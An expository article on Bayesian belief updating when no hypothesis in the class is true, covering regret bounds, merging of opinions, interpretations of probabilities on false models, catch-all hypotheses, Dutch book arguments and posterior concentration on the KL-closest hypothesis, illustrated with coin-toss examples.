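# Belief updating when every hypothesis is wrong

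## What Bayes' rule assumes about the truth

In statistics and much of philosophy, Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a reasoner should change its beliefs in response to evidence. The reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, divides its belief among them, and moves belief toward those that predicted the evidence well. The usual arguments for trusting the outcome depend on one of the hypotheses being true, which is rare in practice. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the statistical literature, starts from the premise that the assumed model almost never matches exactly how the data arose. Since at least the 1960s, statisticians have studied how the rule behaves when every hypothesis is false. Philosophers ask what the resulting beliefs mean, and learning theorists have worked out guarantees that don't require a true hypothesis. The problem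 is most acute for an agent that is smaller than the world it reasons about.

### Updating with three coins

A hypothesis, in this literature, is a probability model: it assigns a probability to every possible run of observations. The hypothesis class is the set of probability models among which the reasoner divides its belief. The prior w(i) is the share of belief on hypothesis i before any data, and the shares add up to 1. The likelihood p(x | i) is the probability of the observed data x under hypothesis i. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 again:

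w(i | x) = w(i) · p(x | i) / m(x), where m(x) = Σⱼ w(j) · p(x | j)

The new share w(i | x) is the posterior. The divisor m(x) is the probability that the reasoner, taking all its hypotheses together, gave to the data. To forecast the next observation, the reasoner averages the hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is the predictive distribution. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) points out that forecasting this way never requires the reasoner to decide which hypothesis is right.

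Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag that holds equal numbers of three kinds, with heads probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the prior on each kind is 1/3. Twenty tosses give 10 heads. The probability of that exact run of heads and tails is 0.5²⁰, or about 9.5 in ten million, for the 0.5 coin and 0.3¹⁰ × 0.7¹⁰, or about 1.7 in ten million, for each of the others. Because the priors are equal, the posteriors are proportional to these probabilities, which makes them about 0.74 for the 0.5 coin and 0.13 for each of the others. The predictive probability of heads is 0.5. One more head would raise it to 0.52, because the 0.7 coin would gain weight and the 0.3 coin would lose it. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the posterior for the 0.5 coin would be 0.9997.

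This learning problem is realizable, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the process that generates the data. The term comes from computational learning theory. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) explains that the original theory of learning from examples assumed that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. Later work by Haussler, and by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, dropped this assumption and required only that the learner do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class. They called this agnostic learning.

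### Log loss and KL divergence

Comparing a reasoner with its own hypotheses takes a way of scoring forecasts. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better:

log loss = −ln q(x)

A forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. A forecast of zero for something that happens has infinite loss. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total log loss over a run of observations equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the whole run. Log loss is also attractive because a forecaster minimises its expected loss by stating the true probabilities, and because the loss depends only on the probability given to what occurred, not on how the forecaster spread the rest. Jewson notes that log loss is the only scoring rule with both properties.

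KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the extra log loss expected per observation from forecasting with a hypothesis Q when the true distribution is P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and the forecaster uses the 0.7 hypothesis, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087 per toss. Over twenty tosses the total is 1.74, and e to the power 1.74 is 5.7, which is how many times more probable the run of 10 heads in 20 was under the 0.5 hypothesis than under the 0.7 hypothesis. So KL divergence also measures how fast, on average, evidence accumulates against a wrong hypothesis when the true hypothesis is also being considered.

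### A guarantee that holds for any data

Every term in the sum m(x) is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

m(x) ≥ w(i) · p(x | i)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln m(x) ≤ −ln p(x | i) + ln( 1/w(i) )

The left side is the Bayesian's total log loss, because the successive predictive probabilities multiply to m(x). The right side is the total log loss of hypothesis i plus a constant. This completes the proof, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives much the same short argument. Regret is how much worse a learner does in total than a stated benchmark, so the Bayesian's regret against hypothesis i is at most ln(1/prior of i).

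In the coin example, the Bayesian's total log loss over the twenty tosses is 14.66 and the 0.5 coin's is 13.86. The regret is therefore 0.80, under the limit of ln 3, or 1.10. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows that regret against a hypothesis always equals the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior to its prior, so regret can approach the limit only as the posterior approaches 1.

The derivation assumes nothing about where the data came from. The tosses could come from a fourth kind of coin, or from an adversary who picks each outcome to make the forecaster do badly. The bound also holds however many tosses there are. If a hypothesis starts with a prior of one in a million, the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 13.8. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of their own environment, Demski and Garrabrant suggest reading the hypotheses as experts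 and the posterior as trust. Trust in an expert rises whenever it predicts better than the Bayesian does, so the Bayesian ends up copying that expert before losing more than the bound allows.

The bound does not guarantee that any of the hypotheses forecasts well. If they all forecast badly, a Bayesian who uses them can forecast badly forever and still satisfy the bound.

### Merging with the true probabilities

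Suppose the truth is in the class, with prior w. The same inequality then gives a much stronger result, because the truth can serve as the benchmark. On average over data generated by the truth, the Bayesian's total excess loss over a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is at most ln(1/w). That excess is a sum of KL divergences, one for each round, between the true probabilities and the Bayesian's forecast. Since these divergences are never negative and their total is finite even over infinitely many rounds, they must shrink to zero, and the forecasts must approach the true probabilities.

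Hutter (2003), in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, shows that the expected number of rounds on which the forecast misses the true probability by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε², where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With three equally likely coins and a tolerance of 0.1, the expected number of such misses is at most about 110 in an endless series of tosses. Hutter notes that this stronger conclusion holds only in expectation and only for an environment inside the class, whereas bounds against the best hypothesis can hold on every sequence.

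In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result, known as merging of opinions. Suppose two reasoners with different priors watch the same stream of data, and the first gives positive probability to every event to which the second does. This condition is called absolute continuity. Their forecasts of the entire future then converge, with probability 1 under the second reasoner's prior. If that prior is the true distribution, the first reasoner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. A class that contains the truth with positive prior weight w meets the condition, because m(x) is at least w times the true probability of x. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

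QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people who disagree about a coin. One starts out expecting heads about 11% of the time, the other about 89%, and both spread some belief over every possible bias. The coin's actual heads probability is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. They disagree more about the full sequence of future tosses, where the largest gap between their probabilities for any single event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

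Strictly, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover that run. Both people spread their belief over a continuum, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, and the true coin fails the theorem's condition. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers it instead. In smooth models with finitely many parameters, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting value whatever reasonable prior it started from. The regret bound also needs adjusting, since no single bias has a positive prior probability. Hutter gives the replacement in the 2006 paper. With d continuous parameters and the truth among their values, the expected excess loss over n observations grows like (d/2) · ln n, which is no longer constant but still goes to zero when divided by n.

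### A wrong prior and a wrong class

A hypothesis class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data. This differs from a badly chosen prior, as the coin example illustrates.

Suppose a reasoner puts 98% of its belief on the 0.3 coin and 1% on each of the others, when the coin is in fact fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, its posterior for the 0.5 coin is 98%. Enough tosses would correct any prior on the 0.5 coin, however small, unless it was exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero.

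If the priors are equal again but the true heads probability is 0.55, none of the three hypotheses is correct. After 1,000 tosses with 550 heads, the posterior favours the 0.5 coin over the 0.7 coin by more than 10¹⁹ to 1, and the forecast is 0.5 to many decimal places. It will stay there because 0.5 is the closest hypothesis, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Compared with forecasting the true probability, this error adds about 0.005 to the log loss per toss, or about 5,000 over a million tosses. Even so, the regret against the 0.5 coin never exceeds ln 3.

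A forecaster who kept three quarters of its weight on the 0.5 coin and one quarter on the 0.7 coin would forecast the true heads probability of 0.55 exactly. A Bayesian could start with those weights but would abandon them as the data came in. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) calls misspecification non-trivial when, as here, some average of the hypotheses predicts better than any one of them. If the true heads probability were 0.9, the misspecification would be trivial, because the 0.7 coin would be the best available forecaster and mixing in either of the others would make the forecast worse.

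Jewson writes that in models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally cannot correct a misspecified model. The restriction to finitely many parameters matters. Joseph Doob published a theorem in 1949 showing that, under very weak conditions, the posterior converges to the true parameter, except possibly on a set of parameters to which the prior gives probability zero. That exception is usually harmless when there are only a few parameters. But Miller warns in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) that when the unknown is infinite-dimensional, such as the whole shape of a distribution, the exceptional set can be very large even if the prior seems well chosen.

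Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published the best-known examples of such failures in 1986. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) argues that many statisticians have been wrong to treat them as curiosities, and gives a simpler example based on the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions. So more data usually corrects a wrong prior, but the exceptions arise in the flexible models that people turn to when they fear that a small class of models is misspecified.

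### Closed, complete and open problems

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in a 1994 textbook on Bayesian theory, sorted problems by how the reasoner's list of models, M, stands to the truth. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give a compact version:

- In an M-closed problem the true model is on the list, though nobody knows which one it is.
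- In an M-complete problem the true model is not on the list. The reasoner can describe a fuller model that expresses its actual beliefs, but works with the list because the listed models are easier to compute with or to explain.
- In an M-open problem the reasoner knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, for want of time, expertise or computing power.

M-closed problems, in which one of the candidate models generated the observations, are hard to find. The only example Vehtari and Ojanen give in *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection* (2012) is a computer simulation. They add that averaging models as if the problem were M-closed has often predicted well anyway, so they do not think the assumption is unreasonable.

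M-complete and M-open problems are both misspecified, and the calculation in Bayes' rule is the same for both. In an M-complete problem the reasoner can judge each listed model against the fuller one, but in an M-open problem it has only the data and must rely on methods such as cross-validation, which hold back some observations to stand in for future ones. The boundary between the two is blurry. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) bases the distinction on whether anyone can conceptualise the process behind the data at all, and notes that the literature does not entirely agree on the definitions.

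The classification also raises a difficulty about the prior. In the M-closed case, w(i) is the probability that model i is true. In the M-complete case, the models are only stand-ins, to be judged against what the reasoner actually believes. Gutiérrez-Peña, in slides for the O'Bayes 2022 conference, summarises Bernardo and Smith's position that assigning probabilities to such models "does not make sense".

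## What it means to give probability to a hypothesis known to be false

The difficulty behind Bernardo and Smith's remark follows from two premises. The first is that a posterior is a degree of belief that a hypothesis is true. The second is that the reasoner is certain that every hypothesis in its class is false. Every prior and posterior should then be zero, and the reasoner could learn nothing from any evidence.

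Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, uses the probability axioms to show that a hypothesis must have probability 0 if background knowledge entails that it is false. Scientists nevertheless give positive probability to hypotheses they know are false, and Vassend calls this conflict the interpretive problem. One example is a formula that relates a tropical storm's maximum wind speed to its minimum pressure. The formula rests on physically impossible idealisations, so scientists know before collecting any data that it is false for every setting of its constants. Linguists likewise compare family trees that falsely assume languages split in an instant and then stay separate forever.

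Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, treats it as a fact that scientists use such models and know them to be idealised. Only the first premise can then be given up, so the probability of a hypothesis must mean something other than belief in its truth. Some statisticians have suggested quoting odds between models instead of probabilities, because they consider models neither true nor false. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two such models are just as hard to interpret.

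### Belief that a hypothesis is the closest

An obvious fix is to interpret a hypothesis's posterior probability as the probability that it is the closest in the class to the true distribution. Walker (2013), in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*, defends Bayes' rule for misspecified classes under this interpretation, with a prior that describes belief about which parameter value is closest.

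Bayes' rule needs a prior and a likelihood for the same proposition. Vassend objects that here the prior is for a hypothesis being the closest to the truth, while the likelihood is for it being exactly true. With the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 coins, the 0.5 coin is the closest whenever the true heads probability lies between about 0.40 and 0.60. If the coin is exactly fair, any particular run of twenty tosses has probability 0.5²⁰. If the reasoner knows only that the 0.5 coin is the closest of the three, the probability of the run depends on where in that range the truth lies. Vassend adds that Walker is aware of the problem.

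Vassend's own proposal is to keep the original hypotheses but change what their probabilities represent. The reasoner still assigns 0.74 to the 0.5 coin, not to the proposition "the 0.5 coin is closest", but that probability now represents how probable it is that this coin is closest. The right measure of closeness depends on the reasoner's goals. Suppose an engineer approximates the curve relating wind speed to pressure by a straight line, and knows that wind speed responds only weakly to pressure. If the engineer wants a building that survives storms, the largest error matters most, and some steep lines cannot be the closest. If closeness meant the smallest gap anywhere between line and curve, any line that crossed the curve would be perfect, and steep lines would deserve more prior weight because they are more likely to cross it. The same background knowledge therefore supports opposite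 priors, depending on the measure of closeness. Bayesians usually keep beliefs separate from goals, but Vassend argues that they cannot here.

This probably does not escape the objection to Walker, because the likelihood is still the probability of the data if the hypothesis were exactly true, while the prior still concerns whether the hypothesis is closest to the truth. Vassend accepts that the standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule depend on the standard interpretation, and that other rules may sometimes be rational. In *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, Niiniluoto (2021) finds the idea basically correct but thinks the technical details need repair.

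It is also unclear whether the closest hypothesis is worth finding. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) study Bayesian decision-makers in a class of linear estimation problems, where "closest" means minimising a chosen distance. They identify sequences of priors under which the posterior concentrates on the closest parameter value, but find that small changes to the priors can prevent this convergence. They conclude that the closest value has limited relevance for decisions.

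### Belief on the supposition that the class is true

In Sprenger's account, a reasoner finds the likelihood, the probability of data under a hypothesis, by supposing that the hypothesis is true and setting aside any knowledge to the contrary. For example, the chance of two sixes from two rolls of a fair die is 1/36 even if no perfectly fair die exists. Sprenger extends this use of supposition to priors and posteriors, so the posterior of 0.74 for the 0.5 coin is the belief the reasoner would have if it supposed that the coin was one of the three kinds. The prior and likelihood then concern the same hypothesis under the same supposition, and Bayes' rule applies as usual.

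Vassend argues that this reading and the closest-hypothesis reading are two forms of the same idea, because a ranking of possible worlds by their similarity to the actual world induces a ranking of hypotheses by their closeness to the truth, and vice versa. Vassend also complains that an earlier draft of Sprenger's paper did not explain how to evaluate the suppositional priors. Sprenger agrees that it did not, but defends the omission on the grounds that subjective Bayesians want to leave room for different rational priors.

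Silence about action is harder to defend. A reasoner that has to bet on the next toss learns from its posterior what it would pay for the bet if the coin were one of the three kinds, which it isn't. Sprenger compares the reasoner to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and then corrects the answer by experience, but leaves open how to make such corrections in general. The reasoner could use its fuller model to make the correction in an M-complete problem, but it has no such model in an M-open one.

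### Fitting a model, then checking it

In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, George Box (1982) divides statistical inference into estimation, which fits a model assuming that it is adequate, and criticism, which checks whether it is adequate. Bayes' rule completely solves estimation, but the posterior contains no information about adequacy. To assess adequacy, Box uses m(x), the probability of the data under the model and prior together.

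In Box's example, an experimenter is about to run 10 trials and has a prior centred on a success rate of 0.2, with about as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, since the outcomes that are no more probable than three successes have a total predictive probability of 0.49. For eight successes, that total is 0.0013. Yet the posterior after eight successes would be centred on a success rate of 0.4 and would show no sign that the data had clashed with the model.

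In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that most statisticians do not believe their models, so a prior cannot be a record of belief. They treat the prior as a regularization device that makes estimates less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. It is one of the model's assumptions, and the statistician can test it along with the others.

Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The next step is to choose some feature T of the data and compare its simulated values with the real one, for example by computing

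Pr( T(simulated data) > T(real data) | real data )

A value very close to 0 or 1 is a sign of misfit. Suppose 100 tosses give 50 heads, but in long streaks, with only 20 switches between heads and tails. The posterior for the 0.5 coin is 0.9997, as before, because the likelihood depends only on the number of heads. About 46% of simulated runs have more than 50 heads, so a check on the number of heads shows no misfit. But fewer than one simulated run in a million would have as few as 20 switches, so a check on switches shows serious misfit.

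Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of American voting that let each state have its own overall leaning but assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. A larger model, in which the effect of income varied by state, showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers never computed the probability that either model was true.

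Some Bayesians object that these checks use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it, and so have little power to detect errors. The check on the number of heads is an example. *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) quotes the reply that low power just means the model fits that feature of the data almost automatically. That is fair, but detecting errors then depends on choosing a suitable T, and someone has to think of counting switches. Gelman and Shalizi compare the scientist to a principal who supervises a "Bayesian agent", an idealised reasoner certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. A reasoner that consists only of its hypotheses and Bayes' rule has no supervisor to choose T.

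Sprenger's account explains what the posterior means while the statistician is using the model, and this one complements it by offering grounds for giving the model up. In a 1995 textbook, Mark Schervish rejected the need for such tests. He held that anyone willing to entertain models outside the class should add them and compute the posterior over the larger class. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct.

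### The catch-all hypothesis

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a reasoner could allow for unlisted hypotheses by giving some prior probability to a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. The hypotheses then cover every possibility, and the probability of each can again be read as a degree of belief that it is true.

The catch-all has no definite likelihood, however, because its likelihood would be an average over all the hypotheses nobody has formulated, weighted by their priors. Suppose the reasoner gives 0.3 to each of the three coins and 0.1 to the catch-all, and then sees 10 heads in 20 tosses. If the catch-all stands for a coin whose heads probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the catch-all's posterior probability is about 0.06. If it stands for some unknown mechanism that was bound to produce exactly this sequence, its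 posterior probability is above 0.99999. Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a catch-all generally changes the posterior substantially.

Adding a catch-all, the hypothesis that all the listed hypotheses are false, is useful only where one of the listed hypotheses might be true. Sprenger points out that a reasoner who is sure they are all false would have to put all its probability on the catch-all, and could no longer prefer one listed hypothesis to another.

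In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a more cautious version called open-minded Bayesianism. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments, so it has no single likelihood. The ratio between the posteriors of two listed hypotheses does not depend on the catch-all, so the reasoner can still compare them but cannot say how probable either is outright. In one variant, the catch-all appears in the calculation with an unspecified probability. In another, the reasoner leaves it out and states every probability relative to the current list, much as Sprenger recommends.

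### Adding a hypothesis after the data are in

When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, open-minded Bayesianism splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and preserves the ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities. Bayes' rule cannot make this change, because it only moves belief among hypotheses already in the class.

Suppose a reasoner with equal priors on the three coins sees 60 heads in 100 tosses. The 0.3 coin now has almost no probability, and the other two have nearly equal probabilities. Then someone suggests a 0.6 coin. The reasoner could give it a prior of 0.1, as it might have done at the start, leave 0.3 for each of the others, and recompute everything from the first toss. Or it could give the new coin 0.1 of its current probability, without counting the tosses already seen in that coin's favor.

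| Coin | Before the suggestion | Prior of 0.1, with credit for past tosses | Weight of 0.1 from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.234 | 0.505 |
| 0.7 | 0.439 | 0.183 | 0.395 |
| 0.6 | not in the class | 0.583 | 0.100 |

Both methods keep the ratio of the 0.5 coin's weight to the 0.7 coin's at about 1.28, but they give the new 0.6 coin very different weights, so preserving the ratio does not determine how much weight the new coin should get. The regret bound now covers only future tosses, and it depends on the method. Over those tosses, the reasoner's total log loss can exceed the 0.6 coin's by at most 0.54 with the first method and 2.30 with the second. Neither method recovers losses from earlier forecasts.

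Giving a hypothesis credit for old data seems right when it would have been natural to list at the start, but is dangerous when someone has built it to fit the data. The hypothesis "this coin had to produce exactly these 100 results" has a likelihood about 10³⁰ times that of the fair coin, so even with a prior of one in a billion billion it would end up with nearly all the probability. The reasoner has to judge, after seeing how well a hypothesis fits, what prior it would have given that hypothesis had it thought of it beforehand.

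In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived the ratio rule from axioms about how a person's choices should change as awareness grows. They called it reverse Bayesianism. When a possibility is eliminated, Bayes' rule divides its probability among the remaining possibilities in proportion to what they already had. Reverse Bayesianism takes the probability for a new possibility from the old ones in the same proportions.

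Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require you to keep your relative confidence in old hypotheses unchanged when you become aware of a new one. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You suspect an affair and doubt that the two are merely good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to you. The suggestion should make you less confident of an affair relative to friendship, although you had already considered both.

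A defender of the rule can reply that the ratio to preserve is the one you held before you saw the visit. The party makes the visit more probable under friendship, and ordinary updating on the visit then explains the change in the ratio. The second counterexample is harder to answer this way. You are wondering whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, when you realise that the difficulty of the language also matters to you. You think the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more probable relative to a comedy than it did before. A defender could say that you have also begun to use old knowledge about the owner, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness often blurs the boundary between old and new commitments.

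The first counterexample depends on a loosely stated hypothesis, since "they are good friends" covers many stories and the party adds another. Fully specified probability models are less vulnerable to this problem, because the data have the same probability under the 0.5 coin whether or not anyone has thought of a 0.6 coin. But the models' priors can still change. If the suggestion of a 0.6 coin makes the reasoner suspect that the bag's owner favours coins biased toward heads, the 0.7 coin should become more probable relative to the 0.5 coin.

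### What the arguments for conditioning still establish

Philosophers call updating by Bayes' rule conditioning, and the best-known argument for it is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. David Lewis devised the version for updating. It survives misspecification if the bets concern observations. With equal priors on the three coins, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.277, and the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first is 0.553. Suppose the reasoner plans to quote 0.5 for the second toss whatever happens on the first. A bookmaker who knows the plan can proceed as follows:

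1. The bookmaker sells the reasoner a ticket that pays $1 if both tosses are heads, for 27.7 cents.
2. The bookmaker buys from the reasoner a ticket that pays 50 cents if the first toss is heads, for 25 cents.
3. If the first toss is tails, both tickets are worthless and the bookmaker keeps 2.7 cents.
4. If the first toss is heads, the bookmaker collects 50 cents, uses it to buy back the first ticket at the reasoner's new price, and again keeps 2.7 cents.

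The loss does not depend on the coin's true bias or on whether the coin belongs to the class. The argument therefore shows that planned forecasts should agree with the prices the reasoner quotes now, but not that those prices are sensible. A forecaster who always says 0.55 and prices every run of tosses accordingly also avoids this loss, although they never learn from the tosses.

A reasoner who bets on the hypotheses themselves, knowing that all of them are false, chooses a certain loss. If it pays 33⅓ cents for each of three tickets, one per coin, and each ticket returns a dollar if its coin is the true one, it breaks even when one of the coins is true and loses a dollar when none is. Sprenger's reading avoids this by making the bets conditional on the class being true, but then no bet ever pays out and a sure loss is no longer possible. The sure-loss argument also requires the bookmaker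 to know the reasoner's plan in advance, so it gives little guidance about hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet.

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace defended conditioning by showing that no other plan for responding to the evidence has higher expected accuracy, judged by the reasoner's present probabilities. Under misspecification, this expectation can be wrong. Suppose the true heads probability is 0.55 and a Bayesian starts with a mixture of coins that forecasts it exactly. The Bayesian expects to do best by conditioning, but would forecast more accurately by keeping the starting mixture.

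Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, asks how much of the justification for those norms still holds if the aim is to find the best hypothesis, in whatever sense, instead of the true one. The argument that the weights should add up to 1 still holds. Suppose the ideal is a weight of 1 on the best hypothesis and 0 on the others. Whichever of the three coins is best, a reasoner who gives each coin 0.5 is at a squared distance of 0.75 from the ideal, while giving each coin 1/3 reduces that distance to 0.67.

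The case for conditioning carries over only partly, because the Dutch book and accuracy arguments both rely on the prior and likelihood forming a single probability distribution. Other measures of evidence generally do not form one with the prior. For instance, if the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest worst-case error, the natural measure of evidence is a hypothesis's worst error so far, not its likelihood. Vassend derives two permissible kinds of rule from conditions such as indifference to the order in which the reasoner weighs the evidence. One multiplies the prior by the evidence score, as Bayes' rule does, and the other adds them and can reduce a hypothesis's weight to exactly zero. Jewson favours defending Bayes' rule as the best compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. This defence does not require any hypothesis to be true.

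## Convergence to the closest hypothesis

Even when every hypothesis is false, the posterior usually concentrates on the one closest to the truth in KL divergence. An example with two hypotheses shows why.

### A race between two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a reasoner divides its belief equally between heads probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9. Each head halves the odds on 0.45 against 0.9, because 0.45/0.9 = 1/2. Each tail multiplies those odds by 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. In logarithms, a head subtracts 0.69 from the odds and a tail adds 1.70, so the average change per toss is

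0.6 × (−0.69) + 0.4 × 1.70 ≈ 0.27

The KL divergences lead to the same number:

KL(0.6‖0.45) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.55) ≈ 0.045

KL(0.6‖0.9) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311

These values are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The difference is about 0.27 nats per toss, which is the average rate at which the log odds shift in favor of the 0.45 hypothesis. The 0.9 hypothesis gains on every head but loses more on every tail, and tails are common enough that the losses outweigh the gains.

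Over n tosses, the expected gain is 0.266n and the standard deviation is about 1.17√n, so luck matters less as n grows. After 20 tosses, the 0.9 hypothesis is still ahead in about 13% of runs, those with 15 or more heads. After 100 tosses, it is ahead in fewer than 1%. A run of 100 tosses with exactly 60 heads gives odds of more than 300 billion to 1 in favour of 0.45.

### What the theorems require

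Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the hypothesis class, where the prior puts its weight, and the true distribution. It may contain several hypotheses, in which case the posterior need not converge. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions for the posterior to converge to a single hypothesis. Exponential models, which include the usual models for coin tosses and normal measurements, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

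With finitely many hypotheses and one closest, the coin argument is nearly the whole proof, since each rival steadily loses ground. An infinite class is harder. No single hypothesis may have positive prior probability, and with so many rivals, some may fit the data well by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, deal with both problems. Their main theorem concerns independent observations from a fixed distribution, and its principal conditions are these:

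- The smallest KL divergence is finite. If every hypothesis gave probability zero to something that happens, none would be closest.
- The prior gives enough weight to hypotheses that are nearly as good as the closest one. For a tolerance ε and n observations, "enough" means at least e^(−Lnε²) for some constant L. With ε = 0.1, n = 1,000 and L = 1, hypotheses within 0.01 nats of the minimum need a total prior of about 45 in a million.
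- The class is not too rich. A limited number of sets, at most e^(nε²), must cover the hypotheses at any given distance beyond ε from the closest, and the data must be able to tell each set apart from the closest hypothesis. In the same example the limit is about 22,000 sets.

The tolerance shrinks as n grows. By the theorem, the posterior probability of hypotheses farther from the closest one than a fixed multiple of the tolerance goes to zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart interpret the tolerance's rate of shrinkage as roughly the best rate at which any method could learn the truth if it were in the class.

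The third condition is more complicated than in a realizable problem, as the coin example shows. When the truth is in the class, the likelihood of any rival divided by the likelihood of the truth averages at most 1, so a rival's likelihood is seldom much higher than the truth's. For the 0.9 coin against the 0.45 coin, the corresponding average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.18, or about 1.27 per toss. This average grows exponentially with the number of tosses because a few runs with very many heads dominate it, even though the ratio shrinks toward zero in almost every long run. Kleijn and van der Vaart avoid this problem by raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of the rare runs. With a power of 1/4, the average falls to 0.97 per toss, and after enough tosses the 0.9 coin is very unlikely to have a much higher likelihood than the 0.45 coin.

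In a misspecified problem, prior weight near the closest hypothesis is not enough by itself to make the posterior converge to that hypothesis. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, and Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes simulations in which the posterior converged to a mixture of hypotheses instead.

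### Whether the closest hypothesis is the one wanted

If someone asks the reasoner which side of the coin comes up more often, it answers tails, and it becomes more certain of this with every hundred tosses. The correct answer is heads, as the discarded 0.9 hypothesis implies.

KL divergence is not to blame here, because 0.45 is also nearer to 0.6 in the ordinary sense. The problem is that this question depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability lies. Imagine a ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads. It is worth 60 cents. A reasoner who believes in 0.45 wrongly refuses it at prices between 45 and 60 cents, and one who believes in 0.9 wrongly buys it at prices between 60 and 90 cents. At 50 cents the 0.9 hypothesis gives the better decision, and at 80 cents the 0.45 hypothesis does. KL divergence adds up the losses from wrong decisions at every price, with a weight of 1/(c(1−c))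 on price c:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ |p − c| / (c(1−c)) dc, taken over prices c between p and q

So the closest hypothesis is a reasonable choice for a reasoner that doesn't know what price it will face, but the wrong one if the price will always be 50 cents.

The weight in this formula becomes very large near 0 and 1, and there KL divergence can disagree with ordinary distance. Suppose a component works 98% of the time, and the hypotheses are 90% and 99.99%. The 90% hypothesis is off by eight percentage points and the 99.99% hypothesis by about two, but their divergences are 0.051 and 0.086, so the posterior concentrates on 90%. The 99.99% hypothesis has the larger divergence because each failure lowers its log-likelihood by 9.2 nats.

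Jewson explains that because log loss has no upper limit, removing an outlier or slightly changing the tails of the model can produce very different inferences. For example, suppose 99% of measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 1% are errors, all recorded as 100. The closest normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 1, so the errors move the answer by one standard deviation of the good measurements. If the hypotheses are instead double-exponential distributions, which have heavier tails, the closest one is centred at about 0.01. A reasoner could also keep the normal model and replace log loss with a loss that limits the influence of extreme observations.

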